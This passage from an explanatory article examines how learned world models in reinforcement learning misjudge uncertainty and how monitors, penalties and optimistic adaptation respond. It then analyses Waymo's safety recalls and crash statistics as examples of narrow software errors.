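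For each trained copy, the researchers picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. The model then predicted 50 steps ahead from each state, ten times. They ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the actual ones.

Disagreement was high at first from the unfamiliar starts but quickly dropped to the level of the familiar starts, while the error in the body positions kept growing. The error also grew from the familiar starts, where disagreement stayed low throughout. Disagreement was therefore informative about a single step but not about the error accumulated over the trip.

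Berger and colleagues attribute this to a pull towards states that are common in the training data. Suppose the delivery robot begins an imagined trip in thick fog, which its model has rarely seen. After a few steps, the model may predict a clear, ordinary street. All five networks make similar predictions from that street, but the robot is still in the fog. In their comparison, when a model that predicted joint positions directly, without a latent state, began from an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high.

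The model also overestimated reward on the imagined trips, probably because a trained agent performs well in the states that are common in its data. Its reward predictions were accurate when it received a real observation before each one.

A planner that adds up MOPO-style penalties along such a trip would penalize the first few steps but barely penalize the later ones, where the predictions are worst. The finding covers one family of models on four simulated tasks, and the evidence for the pull comes mainly from plots of a few imagined trips. Berger and colleagues suspect that the pull comes from how these models compress images. If so, a better measure of uncertainty wouldn't be enough to fix it.

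### Penalties for unfamiliar plans

Another way to make a planner cautious is to measure how unusual each predicted step is. Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, train a network to give a low number, the *energy*, to steps that resemble the recorded data and a high number to others. The planner then maximizes

$$\sum_t\left[r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\,E(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right],$$

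where α is the weight of the penalty. The energy depends on the state, the action and the next state together, so a familiar state that follows from the wrong action can still receive a penalty.

They tested the penalty on the half cheetah after only five episodes of training. CEM alone found plans with high predicted rewards and much lower real ones. Adding the penalty kept the two close together. In a separate test with an ensemble trained for 300 episodes, the penalty raised the average return by 19%, from 10,955 to 13,052, although returns varied by about 2,800 either way. An earlier penalty from *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) did nearly as well, with an average return of 12,967. On three tasks with fewer controls, neither penalty improved planning with such ensembles.

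The gain from adding an unfamiliarity measure to an ensemble suggests that the measure detects some errors the ensemble misses. But it can also flag safe steps and miss errors in familiar ones. Most adversarial plans on Wall and Cube had familiar predicted endings, so Tian and colleagues used their round-trip check instead.

### Comparing predictions with what happens

Once the agent acts, it gets new evidence about its model at every step. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, use this evidence in a monitor for Dreamer agents. The agent's transition model predicts the next 16 observations, and after 16 real steps the monitor computes the average difference:

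$$e_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left|\hat x_{t+i}-x_{t+i}\right|.$$

If the difference passes a threshold, the monitor could trigger an emergency stop. The researchers made a sudden change in each experiment and watched the error, but did not stop the agent.

One simulation increased gravity by 50% while a two-legged figure was walking. The figure soon fell to its knees, and the model's error rose with each fall. In another test, a real 600-gram quadcopter was hit with a broomstick as it flew around a one-metre square. The error was noisier than in simulation because the model had learned from an imperfect simulator, but it still peaked clearly when the broomstick hit.

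A test with a simulated robot arm shows why the threshold is hard to set. The arm picked up a ball and held it at a target, and then a fault made its elbow turn three times as far as before. The smoothed error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0, but it had already reached about 1.5 before the fault, while the arm was fetching the ball. Any fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have stopped the arm while it was working normally.

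*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) proposes a threshold that depends on the range of observations the model expects, which might reduce this problem. Domberg and Schildbach recommend watching individual measurements, since the elbow's speed showed the fault clearly. Some of the changes they tried could not be distinguished from noise in the average error. They describe single cases and give no detection or false-alarm rates.

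They also stress that a large error isn't necessarily dangerous. In a car, for example, an unexpected sideways movement is usually more serious than an unexpected forward one, but the error alone doesn't distinguish between them.

### False alarms and the time left to act

*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) evaluates a monitor by the share of successful runs in which it raises an alarm and the average time it takes to raise one in runs that fail. The average excludes failures the monitor misses, so a monitor that misses most failures can still look fast. A developer also needs to know what share of failures it catches. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), a monitor for software agents raised no false alarms at its strictest setting but caught only 11.3% of failures.

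One family of monitors limits false alarms by placing imaginary bets against the model. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each outcome at odds that would be fair if the model were right. If the alarm is set to go off when the stake reaches 20, a correct model causes a false alarm in at most 5% of runs, however long the monitor runs. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) studies which bets detect a wrong model soonest, and its monitors were significantly faster than existing ones.

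Suppose the delivery robot's model predicts that the wheels slip on 1% of steps, and the monitor bets as if the figure were 10%. Each slip multiplies the stake by 10, and each step without a slip multiplies it by about 0.91. Two slips within the first 18 steps, or 1.8 seconds at ten steps a second, are enough to raise the alarm.

A 5% false-alarm limit is too loose for a fleet, though. If the monitor restarts on each of 10,000 daily trips, it could cause up to 500 needless stops a day. If the probability of a real failure is 1 in 100,000 per trip, that is up to 5,000 false alarms for every real failure. Operators would soon ignore the alarms or switch the monitor off.

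To keep false alarms to one a day, the alarm can sound only when the stake reaches 10,000. This takes four slips in a row at the start of the trip, or five within the first 29 steps. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second can cover more than four metres in that time. It might still be able to stop on a long icy ramp, but at a crossing it might already be in the road, where stopping is dangerous. A quadcopter can't simply switch off its motors in flight either.

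The drained lock gives no warning of this kind, because the model's predictions match what happens until the robot falls over the edge. Such a monitor also can't warn of a mistake in the value function if the transition model predicts every step correctly. KataGo, for example, lost ring-shaped groups of stones even though its transition model was the exact rules of Go.

### Correcting the model during use

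An agent can also respond to a surprise by updating its model. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), an agent that has stopped learning resumes learning after several failed predictions in a row. Other agents update the model after every step, a method called *test-time adaptation*.

The usual method reduces the model's prediction error on the last few steps. *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) argues that this can leave the agent stuck, as in the *Dual-Frontier* example, because it never tries a useful action that its model underrates.

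Their remedy, published in October 2026, is to make the model deliberately optimistic. After each step, they adjust its parameters to reduce

$$L_{\text{pred}}+\alpha L_{\text{plan}},$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the error on the five most recent steps and $L_{\text{plan}}$ is the average predicted distance from the goal over the planner's candidate plans. The actions in those plans stay fixed, so the second term changes the model's predictions to make the plans look more successful. If the agent then reaches the goal, the optimism has paid off. If it doesn't, the failed attempt provides data that correct the model. The idea goes back to work by Kumar and Becker in 1982.

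Mete and colleagues tested three latent models under changes such as blurred or darkened images, new object colours and different masses. When they adapted only the transition model, adapting with optimism raised the success rate by an average of 13.5 percentage points over an unchanged model, while adapting for prediction alone raised it by 6.9 points. On TwoRoom with altered images, both methods lowered success from 61% to about 57%.

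To check that optimism caused the gain, they reversed its sign, which made the model pessimistic about the candidate plans. They compared the variants on darkened images in two tasks.

| Adaptation | PushT | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 44.7% | 70.7% |
| Optimistic about all candidate plans | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Optimistic about the best candidate only | 58.7% | 65.3% |
| Pessimistic about all candidate plans | 32.7% | 60.7% |

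Optimism about only the best candidate did worse than optimism about all of them, perhaps because it mostly reinforces a choice the planner has already made. The optimistic model wasn't consistently better at predicting the steps the agent took, but on Reacher it made better predictions for a successful path that the agent had never followed.

### Optimism or pessimism

The pessimistic variant in the table lowers the expected reward of every candidate plan, whereas MOPO lowers it only where the model is uncertain. The experiment is therefore good evidence against uniform pessimism but little evidence against a targeted penalty, so its results can be consistent with the success of MOPO and MOReL, which also lower expected reward. A targeted penalty does need reliable estimates of uncertainty, which Mete and colleagues say are hard to get when conditions change. They raise this as a drawback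 of other optimistic methods, but it would also affect MOPO's penalty, and the results in *Biased Dreams* support the same conclusion.

The two approaches also correct opposite errors. Optimism helps when the model underrates a good plan, because the agent tries the plan and finds out how good it is, while pessimism helps when the model overrates a bad plan. The failures that concern a developer most, such as the robot in the drained lock, come from overrated plans, and optimism would make those dangerous plans look even better.

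Much then depends on how harmful a failed attempt is. In these experiments, the agent could replan up to 30 times, and a trial counted as a success if it reached the goal at any point. If it pushed a block the wrong way, it lost only a little time. The researchers measured only success rates, so a variant that caused more damage on the way to the goal would have scored just as well. They also reset the model after each task, so what it learned from a failure in one task didn't help the agent in the next. MOPO and MOReL are meant for the opposite situation, in which developers have a fixed set of records and want to avoid expensive or dangerous trials.

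A developer could combine the two by allowing optimism only where mistakes are reversible. The delivery robot might try an unfamiliar route across an empty car park but keep to known routes beside the canal. Someone has to mark these areas in advance, because a robot whose model represents a drained lock as paving would treat the lock as safe to explore, like the car park.

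## Records of automated vehicles in service

Robotaxis do a job similar to the delivery robot's, but they carry passengers on streets where nobody can reset the scene after a mistake. Some of their mistakes are on public record. According to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*, a company in the United States that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if it has already fixed the defect. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, made eight such reports between February 2024 and November 2026.

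In each report, Waymo announces a *recall* and describes the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy. The cars seldom go back to a workshop, because Waymo usually sends them new software over the air. NHTSA also collects crash reports and runs its own investigations.

An automated vehicle predicts how nearby road users will move, estimates a penalty for each possible path and takes one with a low penalty. The motion prediction does part of what a transition model does, and the penalty estimates resemble a value function with the sign reversed. But Waymo doesn't state in its reports which of these parts it trained on data and which its engineers wrote by hand, or whether it used reinforcement learning. It also doesn't list the paths the software rejected, so an outsider can't tell whether a search picked the bad path *because* of an error in its score. The cases are relevant to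 learned models only by analogy, as examples of narrow errors that a company's tests missed and that then changed what a car did.

### A pickup towed backwards

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight along the center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

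Waymo says its software may wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle whose rearmost axle has a large steering angle, which makes the vehicle travel at a lasting angle to the tow truck instead of following in its track. Waymo called this a "persistent orientation mismatch" in a statement printed by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Most vehicles move the way they point, and most trailers follow whatever is pulling them, but the pickup did neither. Waymo doesn't describe the path its software predicted. A prediction based on either pattern would have put the pickup in the wrong place, and a path through its real position could then have looked clear.

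Nobody was hurt, and both cars were moving only a little faster than the pickup. The recall covered 444 cars. Waymo began installing corrected software nine days after the collisions and finished on January 12, 2024. It filed the report in February, after several discussions with NHTSA.

The second collision is better evidence than the first that the error was systematic. A sensor glitch could have caused a single collision, but two cars with the same fault hit the same truck within minutes. If the cars replanned as they approached, each new plan presumably contained the same wrong prediction.

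However, these two collisions are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver by February 2024, according to its statement in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. That comes to one collision per 5 million miles, but both involved the same tow truck. If its driver had taken another street, there would have been no collisions. Other Waymo cars may also have passed the truck safely without anyone recording it, so the error may not always have led to a collision.

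### A pole in an alley

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix was pulling over at low speed in an alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The crash damaged the car and injured nobody. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a crash:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the car's map showed no hard edge between the pole and the driveable surface.
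2. The software gave the pole a low *damage score*.
3. The pole stood in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score. The name suggests that it estimates how much harm hitting the object would do, which could help a car distinguish a drifting plastic bag from a post. If so, the car may have detected the pole and correctly predicted that it would stay still, but misjudged the harm of hitting it. This would be a scoring error, with the same effect as an overestimated value.

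The four conditions needed for this crash probably tend to occur together, which makes it more likely than if they were independent. If they were independent and each held at one pole in ten (an invented figure), all four would hold at one pole in 10,000. But in an alley, a pole is more likely to stand on the driving surface without a kerb, and a car that pulls over has to come close to it. Millions of miles on ordinary streets might include very few places where all four conditions hold, while a robotaxi that picks up passengers in alleys could encounter them every day.

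Removing any one of the conditions prevents the crash, and Waymo addressed more than one. It changed the software to respond better to poles and added the missing road edges to its maps, so the car should now avoid a pole even if one of the repairs fails. All 672 cars had both repairs by June 6, which was 16 days after the crash. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the fault may have been in service for more than two years before anyone noticed it.

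Waymo's May 2025 recall of 1,212 cars also involved fixed obstacles, but the fault was in perception. NBC Washington reports that the software sometimes failed to detect thin barriers such as chains and gates, which led to at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024. Better planning couldn't have corrected this failure, because a planner can neither predict nor score an object that the software hasn't detected.

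### School buses and a changed prediction method

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars sometimes slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove past it while the lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to two parts of the cars' software that went wrong together.

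One part of the software keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Waymo had used this feature for some time without seeing the problem. The other part predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo changed its prediction method in a version released on August 20 and deployed widely in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The first part then made the car drive on.

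The new method may well have been more accurate on average, though Waymo gives no figures. Held-out error wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it measures predictions apart from the rule that uses them. Nor would earlier road tests of the rule, because those cars used the old predictions. This case shows why a developer has to restart the count of failure-free trips after an update.

The trigger was far more common than a pickup towed at an angle. Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on September 22, and its engineers identified the cause in October while analysing an increase in such events. The recall covered 3,067 cars. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault but no collisions. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that a Waymo car drove past a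 bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

Between November 5 and 17, Waymo installed software that prioritizes waiting for a school bus over staying out of another vehicle's way. With this change, a mistaken prediction can no longer make a car that is waiting for a school bus move out of another vehicle's way. The report doesn't establish whether the predictions improved, and a mistaken one could still affect other decisions.

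### After the school-bus fix

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. These incidents raised doubts about the update, but Waymo installed it in stages, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, a November 24 email to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked on NHTSA's behalf about 19 incidents that the district had documented by then.

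NHTSA had already opened an investigation on October 17 in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In November 2026, it opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a remedy works. NHTSA states in its summary that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the remedy was completed on November 17, 2025. The query covers 2,895 cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

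These incidents show that the remedy didn't end the behavior, but it may still have made it less common. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before Waymo completed the repair, while the period after the repair lasted nearly a year. If the rate hadn't changed, the later period would have had almost six times as many incidents as the earlier one, ignoring school holidays. A bare majority of incidents after the repair could therefore mean that the rate had fallen considerably. School districts may also have reported more incidents once they knew what to look for.

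The later incidents have at least two possible causes. Waymo may have removed only part of the original error, or a different error may produce the same behavior. In December 2025, the company said the software issue had contributed to the incidents, which does not rule out other causes. If a different error is responsible, engineers could test the new software on every recorded case of the old error and find nothing wrong. NHTSA's query is meant to identify the cause.

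Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but police can issue one only if someone sees or films the violation. According to Axios, Waymo believed in 2025 that its updated cars handled these situations better than human drivers. That could be true on average even if the software still regularly mishandled one kind of stop.

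### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but drove on. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away.

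This car's software detected the water, unlike the model of the delivery robot that enters a flooded underpass. The software may have underestimated the depth or the harm of getting stuck, or it may have had no rule for stopping on a fast road. Waymo describes only the car's behavior, so the case can't count as evidence for a prediction error or a scoring error.

On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 cars. The final remedy was still under development in May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The temporary measures make a car less likely to encounter a flooded fast road, but their effect depends on how well Waymo can predict where roads will flood. A car that still encounters one may make the same mistake.

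### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations to handle closures. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reports that the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. If the software recognized the zone but gave more weight to another hazard, the error was in the scoring. If it mistook the zone for an open lane, its scores may have been reasonable for an open lane. Waymo doesn't say how many of the events had each cause.

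Waymo's remedy improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also let remote staff help more easily. All 3,871 cars had the new software by June 29.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents involving Waymo cars between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. One car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove on the shoulder. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. In November it recalled 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet, though it had no permanent remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

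It isn't clear whether the June software left the old errors in place or the autumn incidents had new causes. A human driver would treat a ramp-closure sign, a row of cones and a police roadblock as versions of the same instruction. Waymo's software may have handled them separately. If so, fixing how it handled one would do little for the others. KataGo had a similar problem, since training against known ring attacks left it vulnerable to slightly different ones. However, Waymo's faults appeared in traffic rather than in a deliberate search like the one researchers used to find KataGo's remaining faults.

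The incidents also clustered, as the hypothetical robot failures did on flood days. Twelve of the 13 spring incidents happened on two days, so thousands of trips on other days could have suggested that the cars had no trouble with construction.

### An officer hidden from view

Waymo's other November recall involved police officers who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a Waymo car was following an officer's directions but temporarily lost sight of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* cites Waymo's filing, which dates the crash to May 8, 2026. The car had stopped at the officer's signal before passing traffic blocked its view. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

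Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a crash report of a very similar collision in Austin that month. The car was moving at 8 miles per hour, and the crash damaged property but injured nobody. The circumstances fit the recall, though the crash report doesn't mention it.

The software may have treated what the car could see as the whole situation. The officer's signal still applied when the officer was out of sight, just as the bullseye in Talvitie's video game keeps moving in a direction that a single image can't show. Alternatively, the software may have remembered the signal but wrongly calculated that it had expired, or it may have ignored the chance that a vehicle was behind the obstruction. The accounts of the incident describe what the car did but don't show which explanation is correct. Waymo completed the software update on November 6.

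### Which filings name a cause

NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it empty or marked it "not reported" for the towed pickup, the pole, the school buses, the floods and the construction zones. When Waymo does explain an error, the explanation is in the description of the defect or the list of events. The table includes the two recalls from November and the six that Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts up to June 2026.

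| Recall | Cars | What the cars did | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Hit a pickup towed at an angle | Wrong prediction of its motion |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole | Low damage score and a gap in the map |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains and gates | Failure to detect them |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses | New prediction method combined with an older rule |
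| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater but drove on | None, only the behavior |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Wrong priorities, failure to recognize the zone, or both |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | None in press accounts |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of an officer | None in press accounts |

The towed pickup is the clearest example of a prediction error, and the pole of a scoring error. In the school-bus case, a change in prediction led to the wrong action, but only because another rule acted on it. The construction-zone case may also be a scoring error. At most four of the eight recalls, as Waymo describes them, resemble the errors studied in learned models, and Waymo doesn't state for any of these four that the faulty part was a learned one.

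Half of the recalls date from 2026, but that doesn't mean the software got worse, because the number of cars grew tenfold between the first recall and the last. If each car drives as much as before, the fleet encounters any given trigger about ten times as often, so an error that used to appear once in two years would appear about every ten weeks. Waymo's freeway service, which launched in November 2025 according to Roads & Bridges, also exposed the cars to situations that are rare on city streets.

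### Miles driven and crash rates

By July 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about 2 million a week, according to NHTSA figures reported by NPR. The software with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about nine weeks. At that pace, the cars drove roughly 18 million miles in those weeks, so the 12 citations amount to about one per 1.5 million miles.

Measured this way, the fault looks rare, but most of those miles had no stopped school bus. For a child getting off a bus, the relevant figure is the share of stopped buses that Waymo cars passed illegally. Calculating that share requires the number of stopped buses the cars encountered, which Waymo's report doesn't include.

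According to NPR, Waymo claimed in December 2025 that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates. The figure was 92% in June 2026, according to Engadget. By November, Rivers was citing a claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. Waymo produced all three figures, and they depend on how well its human benchmark matches the roads its cars drive on. NPR also mentions outside analyses by Ars Technica, a technology news site, and Understanding AI, a newsletter, both of which support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

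A low crash rate is compatible with a series of recalls, because a fault can be serious without having caused a crash yet. The school-bus fault and the closed-lane incidents in the autumn of 2026 led to no known collisions, so they could not have raised the crash rate.

The comparison also supports Waymo, though. Its crash figures already include any serious injuries that hidden errors have caused so far, and if the figures are right, the total is still far below that of human drivers. A city that cared only about the number of injuries would have good reason to prefer the robotaxis. The figures are much weaker evidence about an error that could cause many severe crashes in a short time, such as one that affected every car in a city during the same storm. Deaths are also too rare for a precise comparison over a few hundred million miles.

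### Crashes without errors and errors without crashes

A crash doesn't necessarily reveal a fault in the software. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked before hitting her. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an investigation without naming a cause. A car with perfect predictions of every visible person might still have hit her. But software that gave more weight to the chance of a child stepping out might have driven past the queue more slowly.

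The public never learns of most errors that don't cause crashes. The first known school-bus event led to no citation, and Waymo learned of it from its own monitoring. Waymo also told NHTSA that it had identified collisions with chains and gates as a weakness, and was working on software updates, before the agency asked about them. Its internal records must therefore contain near misses, simulated crashes and rejected software versions that outsiders can't count. Anyone with those records could estimate how often testing catches an error before release. The recalls list only errors that testing missed or that Waymo hadn't yet repaired.

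Outsiders also can't run the experiments that would identify a cause. Lutter's team replaced a learned model with a perfect simulator and checked whether the bad plans disappeared. To do the same for the construction zones, an investigator would need Waymo's planner, the sensor data recorded at the time, and the scores of the rejected paths. Without them, the company's description is usually the only account of what went wrong inside the car.

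All eight recalls come from one company, whose cars may fail differently from its competitors' cars. A recall can also begin only after someone notices the error. If the tow truck in Phoenix had been carrying the pickup straight, both Waymo cars would probably have driven past it, and the prediction error would have remained in all 444 cars.
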